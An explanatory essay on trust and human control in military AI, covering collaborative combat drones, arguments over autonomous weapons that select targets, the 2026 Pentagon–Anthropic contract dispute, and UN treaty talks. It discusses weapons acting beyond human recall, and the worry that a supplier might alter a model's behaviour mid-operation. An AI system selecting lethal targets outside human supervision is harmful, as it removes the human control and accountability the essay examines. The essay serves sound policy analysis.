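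In July 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced that an FQ-44 prototype had fired an AMRAAM missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. It also quotes Gen. Dale White as saying that the drone could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters."

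The two statements are consistent if the pilot decides to shoot and the drone handles the remaining steps, such as moving into range and passing the target's position to the missile. But the Air Force did not explain who picks the target or what the parameters are. If the pilot marks one enemy aircraft, the drone is semi-autonomous under the directive, which is what the Air Force calls it. If the pilot's parameters were "any enemy fighter in this block of sky for the next ten minutes", the pilot would have named a type of target and a place, and the drone would be an autonomous weapon. The Air Force's assurance could be true in either case.

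By late 2026 the programme had reached early production and increasingly realistic trials. Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that the first FQ-44 built at Anduril's Ohio plant had left the line by the end of July. Trevithick (2026) reported in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* that the FQ-42A was flying alongside crewed fighters in September, with proper teaming trials still to come. In October, an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first time. Officials hope to field the aircraft before the 2030s.

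Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, has said that pilots in the trials at first wanted every piece of information and control over every detail. As they grew more comfortable, Seck quotes him as saying, their response became "Nah, I don't need to see that."

Supporters of partnership can read Helfrich's anecdote as trust growing with experience, which frees pilots to think about the battle. It could equally describe pilots who have stopped looking at information they will one day need. Which reading is right depends on what information they gave up and how reliably the drone handles it, and the anecdote includes neither detail.

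### What Groom and Nass think a teammate needs

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who studied how people respond to technology, challenged the idea of robot teammates in *Can robots be teammates?* (2007). They compared robots with what research on human teams had found that successful members do. Groom (2008), in *What's the Best Role for a Robot?*, restates the requirements. Teammates must:

- share a common goal
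- share mental models, which are their working pictures of the task and of each other
- put the group's needs before their own
- see their dependence on each other as a good thing
- know their roles and fulfil them
- trust each other

A team may never accept a member that doesn't meet all six requirements, or may reject it when something goes wrong. Groom argues that all six depend on conversation. People who cannot talk properly with a robot cannot be certain that it shares their goal, so they cannot trust it when the risks are high. Groom gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot that goes into a burning space, stays there and destroys itself, even though avoiding danger is one of its goals. People who had thought of it as a teammate would probably feel betrayed.

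A CCA meets some of these requirements better than others. It can fulfil a role, and it puts the group's needs first, but only because it has no needs of its own. That is one reason an air force would send it ahead of the crewed jets. It has no attitude toward depending on others. It does not trust the pilot, because it has nothing to lose if the pilot lets it down, so any trust between them is the pilot's trust in the aircraft.

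*Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023) reports that Groom and Nass concluded people should think of a robot as a tool if computers can't have the properties required of a teammate. A tool extends what a person can do. For example, a search robot lets rescuers look into places they could not safely enter, and they can use it without wondering whether it shares their values.

Groom wrote in 2008 that no robot had come close to holding a full conversation, but language models now converse fluently. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the debate, cites researchers who expected such progress and who see the abilities machines still lack as engineering problems rather than inherent limits. Fluent conversation only partly answers Groom's argument, though, because teammates talk to find out whether they mean the same thing, and a machine's explanation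 of its action may not match the process that produced the action.

The requirements also come from studies of people, which makes them hard for anything else to meet. The same review suggests looking at teams of humans and dogs. A dog cannot discuss the plan for a raid, yet few soldiers would object to calling a dog and its handler a team. Conversation therefore seems too strict a requirement for being on a team. It is more plausible as a requirement for the hardest jobs, in which one member has to act alone when the plan has just failed.

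### Predicting a machine and trusting its reasons

In *Trust but Verify* (2018), a paper about weapons, Heather Roff and the philosopher David Danks distinguish two kinds of trust, which their slides for *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* call "thin" and "thick". Thin trust means knowing what something will do, and it works in familiar situations. Thick trust means knowing why someone acts, and it carries over to situations new to both parties. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a lorry, but they need thick trust in each other because a battlefield changes quickly and no training can cover everything that might happen.

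Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers can trust something in battle if they can predict what it will do, or if they understand its values, beliefs and dispositions.
2. War keeps producing situations that nobody trained for.
3. A weapon that deserves to be called autonomous adapts to those situations, so soldiers cannot firmly predict what it will do.
4. Soldiers therefore need to understand why it acts.
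5. The way armed forces now buy weapons, train with them and deploy them gives soldiers no means of gaining that understanding.
6. So soldiers currently have no route to trusting an autonomous weapon.

Giving a weapon more autonomy can make soldiers trust it less. A drone that follows a fixed route is easy to trust in the narrow sense that its crew can predict where it will go. If engineers let it replan when it meets an unexpected radar, it becomes more useful, but the crew can no longer predict its route.

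Roff and Danks's argument covers only weapons that select and attack targets unaided, respond to changes in context and plan beyond the immediate goal. They expected such weapons in the near future. A CCA that waits for a human pilot to choose a target doesn't fit that description, although its tactical software does some of the planning.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. According to British doctrine, an autonomous system's individual actions can be unpredictable while its overall activity is not. A pilot may have no idea which way a CCA will turn but have excellent evidence that a separate lock prevents it from releasing a missile without a command. The pilot then needs only thin trust in the lock. This reply works well for a drone that waits for permission, but less well for a weapon that chooses among the vehicles in a valley, because keeping the weapon inside the valley does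 not ensure that it can tell a launcher from a school bus.

### Whether the argument also rules out lieutenants and dogs

Roff and Danks's argument would be flawed if it also ruled out trusting human subordinates, who are unpredictable too. Suppose a captain sends a lieutenant to hold a bridge, and a bus arrives carrying both civilians and armed men. The captain gave no order for this and can't predict exactly what the lieutenant will do. But the captain knows what the lieutenant cares about, has heard the lieutenant explain earlier decisions, and had much the same training. Armies spend years giving officers this knowledge of one another, so the fifth step of the argument fails for the lieutenant.

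The case is harder if the lieutenant joined the unit the night before, because the captain knows almost nothing about this person's values. The captain still relies on the lieutenant, based on rank, training and a general knowledge of people. Roff and Danks could call this an indirect form of thick trust, since people have enough in common for the captain to guess at the newcomer's reasons. But it also closely resembles predicting one officer's behaviour from the record of many others, and engineers can compile a similar record for a machine. A machine's record would be a poorer guide in one respect, because the captain can fill gaps in what is known about the lieutenant by imagining what a decent person would do, but this would not help predict what an image classifier would do.

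Perry, a US Air Force officer, tries to apply the human model to AI in *Trust But Verify: The Character, Competence, & Control of Large Language Models*. Perry judges language models for military use on character, competence and control, using published tests of qualities such as ethics, truthfulness and robustness. No model was perfect, but some suited a given mission better than others. This is a sensible way to choose software, but it probably doesn't measure character in the sense that matters to the captain. A score on an ethics test records how a model answered the test's questions, so it supports only thin trust.

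The service dog causes more trouble for the argument. It can't explain itself, nobody knows exactly what it believes, and it may react unpredictably to a strange situation. Soldiers still follow dogs along roads that may be mined. Roff and Danks have an answer in one of their own remedies, which is modelled on military animals. They suggest giving an autonomous weapon a specialist "handler" who would know it the way a dog handler knows a dog. The rest of the squad could then rely on the handler's judgment of when to use it.

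So their argument allows for trust in a dog, but it implies that the trust belongs mainly to one person who has earned it through long contact, and that the others rely on that person's trust. There is little research on how this works. Michenaud, Bovet and colleagues (2024), in *Human-dog trust and cohesion within French military canine teams*, found few earlier studies of such teams in the French Army and began by interviewing 16 handlers.

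The comparison with dogs has limits as well. Dogs and people share fear, hunger and attachment, so a handler can read a dog's posture in a way that nobody can read a drone's. A dog searching for explosives also does a narrow job, and a person decides what happens after it finds something. A handler who knows one dog well still knows little about the next, whereas drones running the same software should all behave alike. One handler's experience could then help hundreds of crews, but any flaw the handler had missed would be present in every drone.

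Roff and Danks's other two remedies are to train the weapon with the full unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions, and to change how armed forces develop and buy weapons so that everyone involved understands them. The CCA programme has started to do something similar. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, ordinary operators rather than engineers or test pilots ran every flight of the FQ-44 prototype in an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and helped work out the procedures for using it.

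Other features of the programme may make trust harder to build. Helfrich said after the exercise that "an 85% solution" in operators' hands now was far better than a perfect one that never arrived. Operators may therefore be learning about a machine that is still changing. The Air Force also buys the aircraft separately from the software that flies it, an approach that the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls "software sold separately". A pilot who has learned how an FQ-44 behaves with one company's software may have to start again when an identical-looking aircraft runs another's.

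### How teaming shades into autonomous weapons

If trust grows with experience, operators may hand over more of the work to the machine, eventually including the choice of targets. Aiden Warren and Alek Hillas, researchers at RMIT University in Melbourne, argued in 2020 that the boundary between human-machine teaming and lethal autonomous weapons is imprecise. Both depend on the same advances in AI, and both raise doubts about reliability in combat. Teaming aims to build trust in robots and algorithms, while the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether people can trust them to select and attack targets without further human intervention.

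The CCA supports their point. Like the missile sent on two different missions, an FQ-44 could make either kind of attack with the same software and radio link, and an outside observer could not tell which kind it was.

The directive's definitions may still be more precise than the boundary between these two terms. "Teaming" describes how people and machines divide a task, and "autonomous weapon" describes what the machine may do about targets, so a weapon can fit both descriptions. For example, a ship's automatic defensive gun is an autonomous weapon, and it is reasonable to call the gun and the sailor who supervises it a team. Governments sometimes present teaming as the alternative to autonomous weapons, as Work did in Brussels, but calling an arrangement a team does not guarantee that people will make the decisions on lethal force. A government that wants to promise this has to specify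 who selects the target.

### Where the two sides part

The deepest disagreement is over whether trusting a machine should mean more than having good grounds to predict what it will do. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, holds that people trust an AI when they have certain expectations of its behaviour, without assuming that it has intentions or morals. It adds that good performance alone does not produce this trust, which also depends on training, leadership and how a force organises its command. Roff and Danks think that expectations about behaviour are enough for equipment but not for a weapon that adapts. *How much trust is enough?*, a teaching card on military ethics, quotes a common definition of trust that allows for both views, because it refers to positive expectations of another's "intentions or behaviour".

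Suppose the software of a collaborative combat aircraft has flown 10,000 simulated missions without attacking a friendly or civilian aircraft. Then, in a real battle, an airliner with a dead transponder strays into the area, a situation the simulations never included. A pilot who knew a human wingman's reasons for acting could be fairly confident that the wingman would hold fire, but the software's record gives no such confidence. Someone who equates trust with prediction can reply that a good prediction includes the limits within which it holds, and that the pilot should not rely on the software outside them. Supporters of either view would advise the pilot to keep the decision to fire.

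On the prediction view, enough varied testing could eventually justify letting the drone choose. Roff and Danks doubt this for any truly autonomous weapon, because war will always produce situations that the tests did not cover. This is a strong point, but it also brings the two views closer together. On Roff and Danks's own account, knowing a comrade's reasons is valuable largely because it helps a soldier predict what the comrade will do. If engineers found another way to predict a machine's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, much of the need for thick trust would disappear. The remaining difference would be moral, since a soldier can blame a comrade for a betrayal and demand an explanation, but can only repair or replace a drone.

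Some of the trust may belong with people. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, notes that trust in a system depends partly on trust in its owner, its inventor and the organisation that issues it. A pilot could have thin trust in the drone but thick trust in the engineers who tested it and the commander who cleared it for the mission. This avoids crediting software with values, but it puts a heavy burden on people the pilot may never meet.

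Lawyers have a further reason to be wary of the word "trust". McFarland points out in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that trusting an AI means accepting some uncertainty about what it will do, whereas legal discussion usually concerns how people can reliably guide it. An air force might raise its pilots' trust in a drone without making the drone any easier to control.

The two sides also disagree about the effects of the word "teammate". Critics worry that it leads people to credit a machine with loyalty and common sense, and so to check it less, when people under stress already tend to follow machines too readily. But Konaev and colleagues report that users often start with high expectations of an intelligent system and then, after it makes an error, rate it as less reliable than it is. Calling a machine a teammate could therefore lead people to trust it too much at first and too little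 after an error.

Calling the machine a tool may not prevent this. Groom cites a study in which half of the families who owned a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, formed a social relationship with it, giving it a name and talking to it. Groom also mentions anecdotes of soldiers who named their bomb-disposal robots and grieved when the robots were badly damaged. Nobody had told these people that the machines were teammates. The word "team" might even encourage people to check the machine's work, since members of a good aircrew challenge each other's mistakes, while few people question a tool that has always worked.

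An experiment could help settle whether armed forces should call machines teammates. Researchers could give two groups of pilots the same drone software with the same planted errors, describe it to one group as a teammate and to the other as a tool, and count how many errors each group caught. If the "teammate" group caught fewer, armed forces would have a good reason to stop using the word. If the groups did equally well, the name would matter much less than what the pilots could see on their displays.

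## The case for letting some weapons select their own targets

A person who must decide whether to fire may be too slow, out of radio contact, in danger, or too frightened to judge well. The case for autonomous weapons starts from these problems, and it doesn't depend on letting machines select targets everywhere. Its more careful supporters want commanders to be free to use such weapons where they judge them suitable, as the US directive already allows. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) presents the main task as making sure that machines carry out what commanders and operators intend. On that view, a commander can decide on an attack without approving each shot.

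### Attacks too fast for people

If a ship's radar picks up twelve missiles 25 kilometres away, flying just above the sea at 300 metres per second, they will arrive in about 83 seconds. An officer who had to approve each interception in turn would have at most seven seconds per missile, and less once the interceptors' flight time is counted. An automatic mode can deal with all twelve at once. The military case for using it here is very strong, because the ship may otherwise be lost and almost nothing civilian flies that low and fast.

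Automatic defences may also spare civilians. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the talks held under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), gives the example of C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Stopping the shells gives troops at a base time to find out who fired them and who lives nearby, when they might otherwise have to fire back at once, perhaps into a village.

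But the argument from speed supports only weapons that respond to an attack already under way. Operators don't have to decide within seven seconds whether to attack a parked lorry. Fast defences can also hit the wrong targets. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. If both sides automate their responses, people may also have no time to stop an exchange of fire that began with a false alarm.

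### Jammed radio links

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people believe autonomous weapons would let forces operate where jamming keeps traditional systems out. The war in Ukraine has made jamming a practical concern.

Many attacks under jamming don't need an autonomous weapon, though. A missile aimed at a particular bridge can fly there without a communications link, and it is semi-autonomous because a person chose the bridge. Autonomy helps most where other weapons fall short, against targets that nobody has found yet, such as rocket launchers that hide, fire and move. But if jamming has cut the link, nobody can call the weapon back if a refugee convoy stops beside the launcher.

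Supporters can reply that a commander limits the area, time and type of target in advance. This reply is convincing for a weapon that homes in on military radars in an empty valley, since few civilian objects emit similar signals. It is much weaker for one that has to tell military lorries from civilian ones on a busy road.

### Fewer soldiers in danger

Armed forces also want machines to take risks that soldiers now take. In its 2018 paper, the United States pointed out that robots can scout ahead of a patrol where an ambush is likely. Soldiers who are further from the enemy can wait before shooting, which may also spare civilians.

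Most of this benefit comes from taking people out of the vehicle, which remotely piloted drones already do. Letting the machine select targets adds a smaller benefit, which is that one person can send out more machines and nobody has to keep transmitting from a control post that the enemy could locate. RAND's estimate for driverless supply trucks doesn't measure this added benefit, because the trucks don't select targets.

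Critics fear that governments will go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers may die. That is plausible but hard to test. It also applies to piloted drones and long-range missiles, so it is a reason to worry about remote warfare in general more than about weapons that select their own targets.

### Errors made by frightened or tired people

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the situation is unclear, even if it is destroyed as a result. It feels no fear or anger. It could combine data from more sensors than a person can follow, and engineers could design it not to distort new information to fit earlier assumptions. It might also record and report abuses by the soldiers around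 it.

Arkin proposed software called an "ethical governor", which would check each planned attack against coded rules and block any attack that broke them. He expected weapons with such software to make mistakes, but fewer than people make, and he supported a moratorium on their use until they met that standard.

There is good evidence of the human failings against which autonomous weapons are compared. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, cited by Arkin, about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating non-combatants, for example by hitting them or damaging their property without need. Stress also distorts what people see. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported it descending towards them.

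The evidence that machines would choose the right targets is much weaker. The United States argued from examples, the best known being the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Another is a missile designed to deliver a ten-pound warhead within a metre of its intended target. But a person chooses where to point the laser, and these examples show only that guidance helps a weapon hit a target someone has already chosen.

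The paper's CBU-105 bomb comes closer, because it releases smaller munitions that use sensors to find and attack individual armoured vehicles. The paper compares it with a bomb that scatters unguided munitions over an area, and it is surely better than that. But the paper does not compare it with a person who looks at each vehicle before attacking it, which is the comparison that matters to Arkin's argument. Two of the paper's other proposals, software that alerts commanders to civilians and software that predicts a weapon's effects, would work just as well with a person selecting the targets.

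The best objection to Arkin is that a drone operator far from the fighting is also in no danger and can wait for a better view, so the alternative to an autonomous weapon need not be a frightened soldier with a rifle. Fear for one's own life is therefore a reason to use uncrewed weapons, but not to let them select targets. Arkin's argument keeps some force because tiredness, anger and mistaken expectations can still affect a distant operator. A fair test would give the same scenes to operators alone, to software alone, and to operators whom the software warns of possible mistakes. The scenes would have to include people surrendering and civilians carrying tools that look like weapons.

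A lower error rate would not address every objection to weapons that select their own targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a document excerpted by the Arms Control Association, argues that they threaten human agency, moral responsibility and dignity.

Supporters can also point out that machines improve. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told diplomats in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that it made little sense to ban weapons based on the state of technology at the time. This is a fair argument against a permanent ban based only on current errors, but it doesn't help a commander decide whether to use this year's weapon.

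### Whether rivals leave any choice

The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A ban might not remove that pressure. CNAS (2015) expected some states to keep developing the weapons even if efforts to ban them largely succeeded. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.’s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons* counts several existing systems as lethal autonomous weapons, including the British Brimstone missile and a South Korean sentry gun. If that is right, a ban would have to remove weapons that armies already own.

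The argument that a country needs autonomous weapons because its enemies have them is strongest when only a fast weapon can stop another fast weapon. In other cases, copying the enemy's weapon may not be the best response. An army facing a drone swarm, for example, may get more from jammers and guns than from a swarm of its own. Every government can also make the same argument, so rivals come to see each other's precautions as threats. Nor does the argument show that the weapons work, and an army that rushes unreliable ones into service to keep up may endanger its own soldiers first.

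### A new command and a warning about haste

The Trump administration has embraced the military argument for these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth concluded from Ukraine that armed forces need a system built to adapt quickly, not just one winning type of drone. The command is to have a four-star commander and powers like those of a military service, so that it can both buy equipment and use it.

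In December a team called Project Agincourt was still planning the command. The team's memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, set deadlines of 31 December for consulting Congress about the new powers and 7 January for nominating a commander. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. The approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers. Remotely piloted drones fit that mission as well as autonomous weapons do, so the command's name does not show whether people or weapons will select the targets.

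Some opponents object to the pace. On 12 June, a week after President Trump ordered the rewrite of the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the danger of shortening tests to field weapons sooner. His concern was largely military. He warned that a hastily tested weapon might kill American or allied troops, or civilians in a country that hosts American forces, and that the host might then close its bases or airspace to the United States. An enemy who understood this could manipulate the weapon to cause such an accident. Gallego asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory.

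Gallego's warning is about how to adopt autonomous weapons, and a supporter of them could accept all of it. Slower testing can also harm soldiers if it delays a weapon that would have protected them. But the warning weakens the claim that haste is the safe response to rivals, because the United States could lose bases over a single accident, and no number of drones would replace them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to combine wider use with firmer rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the draft defence bill that it finished on 10 June, which urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law. Weapons would have to:

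- let people supervise them, step in and end an attack
- have a fail-safe that allows manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

The committee also wanted a central record of failures and near misses, and a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. It gave the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that the weapons work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

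A strict reading of the demand for supervision would rule out a weapon that hunts for targets beyond the range of any radio link, where autonomy offers some of its greatest military benefit. In its version, the House committee told the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but left more of the detail to the department.

The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated the same day, has sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy in uncrewed boats. The two chambers still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Neither text was yet law, so the rules proposed in June did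 not bind the Pentagon.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the dispute over who may decide that a machine is ready went to court. Anthropic makes Claude, a general-purpose language model that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company in late 2025 to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

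The Pentagon's central argument was that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that "military authority and operational control belong to the Commander-in-Chief" and to the department, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, raised a practical concern that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call in real time to get an exception to the company's limits.

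Anthropic's central argument about weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The company denied seeking any part in operations. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* reports that its head of policy, Sarah Heck, stated under oath that the company had offered contract wording disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful decisions. Anthropic also gave evidence that it could not see, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it.

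Much of the disagreement was over the word "lawful". US law and policy do not ban autonomous weapons, so a contract for all lawful uses would let the Pentagon decide, through its own reviews, when Claude was good enough to select targets. The department can argue that an elected government is accountable for such decisions and that no army can make plans that depend on a supplier's moral judgment. Anthropic can argue that a manufacturer knows how its product fails and may decline to sell it for a job the product cannot do safely. Both positions are reasonable, and neither depends on whether autonomous weapons are acceptable in principle.

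On 24 February Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

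The courts reached different results. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused one of the two laws. It also noted that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat. Judge Rita Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates by reserving control over lawful uses.

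On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic cannot access a deployed model, but this only partly answers that fear, because the company could train a later version to refuse certain tasks. But Anthropic gave evidence in California that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it.

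The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

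## The case for a legal requirement of human control

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, waive its reviews, or buy software from a supplier with looser terms than Anthropic's, and the directive does not bind other countries. Many governments and campaigners therefore want a treaty to set how much control people must keep over an attack, whatever an army's own policy allows. They usually call the standard "meaningful human control", under which a person understands an attack well enough, and has enough influence over it, to make the decision and be responsible for it.

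Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and later handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which any member could join. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

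### What the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots want

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the laws of war, called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on any that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons under strict limits on their targets, the area and length of their operation, and the scale of their use. Armies might have to keep them away from places where civilians are present. A person would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to step in and switch it off in time.

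The ICRC would limit the permitted weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and military radars. A school can also become a lawful target if soldiers fire from it, but only while they are using it that way, and a sensor that recognises schools cannot detect whether the soldiers have left. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) asked the expert group to include both this limit and the ban on weapons that target people in any binding text.

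Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants bans on some autonomous weapons and rules for the rest. It objects above all to weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that by August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, which the campaign wanted to become law. In *Box IV* (2026), its statement on the draft's section on testing, training and legal reviews, the campaign asked the group to delete words that set those measures apart from states' legal obligations.

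Neither organisation asks for a person to approve every shot. A ship's automatic missile defence could pass the ICRC's test, because its targets are military by nature and a sailor can stop it. The more careful supporters of autonomous weapons also accept limits on them, but they disagree with the two organisations about weapons that target people and about whether each government may set its own limits.

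### Judgments that an attack requires

The law of war requires an attacker to direct attacks only at military targets (distinction), not to attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality), and to take feasible precautions, including checking what the target is. Supporters of a treaty argue that these duties require judgments about particular situations that software cannot make.

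Proportionality is probably the hardest rule to automate. Two identical rocket launchers might be parked beside blocks of flats, one about to fire on a city and the other with a broken axle and no rockets left. Destroying the first might justify some risk to the residents, while destroying the second would gain almost nothing. A drone's camera could show the same thing for both, because the difference lies in what the commander knows about the enemy and plans to do next.

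Distinction becomes difficult when the target is a person, whose status can change faster than a tank's usually does. A soldier who is surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, is no longer a lawful target but may look much the same as a minute earlier.

The usual reply is that the law places these duties on people, who can carry them out before they send the weapon. A commander might confirm that a valley contains no flats, judge that any launcher there is worth destroying, and send a weapon to search the valley for half an hour. The expert group accepted the premise of this reply in its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which places the obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines."

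The reply works for the empty valley, but it gets weaker as the area and the time grow, because the facts the commander relied on may change after launch. A family may move into an abandoned farmhouse, or the launcher may drive into a village.

In September 2026, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said the weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm. The delegate also said that human control was important, but that each state should decide what form it takes.

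Hardly anyone in the talks disputes that existing law applies, but states have not agreed on what it requires of a commander who sends out one of these weapons. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, found no international agreement on prohibited uses of LAWS beyond the general rules, or on shared measures for complying with those rules. One army could let a weapon search for targets for ten minutes and another for a week, and both could claim to be obeying the same law. This is a good reason to write more specific rules, but it doesn't by itself show that they should include a ban.

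### Who answers for a machine's choice

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. Sparrow then looked for that person in the case of a machine that learns and makes its own choices:

- The programmers cannot foresee what the machine will do after it has learned from experience, and they may have warned the army about this.
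- The commander sends the machine into battle but does not control which target it chooses.
- The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.

Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use a weapon if no one can fairly be blamed for what it does. This lack of anyone to blame is known as the "responsibility gap".

Many lawyers cite the doctrine of command responsibility. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, require commanders to prevent breaches of the law by people under their command. Commanders are responsible if they knew, or had enough information to know, that a breach was coming and did not do what they could to stop it. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, treats these articles as the legal basis for responsibility when an AI system recommends a strike.

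The doctrine of command responsibility fits autonomous weapons badly. It holds commanders responsible for failing to prevent war crimes by their subordinates, but a weapon has no intentions and so cannot commit a war crime. It is simpler to hold commanders directly responsible for their decision to use the weapon. An officer who sends a weapon that cannot tell army lorries from school buses into a busy town has acted unlawfully, whatever the weapon hits. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, took this view in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), saying that the commander remains accountable because nobody can hold a machine accountable.

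This closes much of the accountability gap but not all of it. A careful commander might confine a weapon that passed every test to a sensible area, and the weapon might still mistake a wet ambulance for an armoured vehicle because light reflects off it in a way that no tester anticipated. If people die, the commander neither intended nor foresaw their deaths and has probably committed no crime. The state may owe compensation, but no individual is to blame.

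There may also be nobody to blame when a fin jams on a guided bomb and the bomb falls on a house, but few people think that makes guided bombs immoral. Sparrow's supporters can answer that a jammed fin is a rare breakdown, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses targets in normal operation. The more choices armies leave to such weapons, the more deaths there may be for which nobody can be blamed. But tight limits on targets, area and time would make the results easier to foresee, so it would be fairer to blame a commander who ignored a risk. The argument therefore supports strict rules on use better than a complete ban.

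Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomes the December draft's statement that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, but the statement does not specify which person is responsible. The draft's other measures help more with that: a responsible chain of command, controls that operators can understand, training in what the weapon can and cannot do, and investigation of incidents that may have broken the law. These measures would also have to protect operators from blame for decisions they had little power to influence, which has been a problem in actual cases.

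### Whether it is wrong to leave a killing to a machine

Some opponents would object even to autonomous weapons that never made a mistake. Hinds told NPR that letting an algorithm decide who lives and dies was "a moral red line that we cannot cross", and that better technology could not solve the problem.

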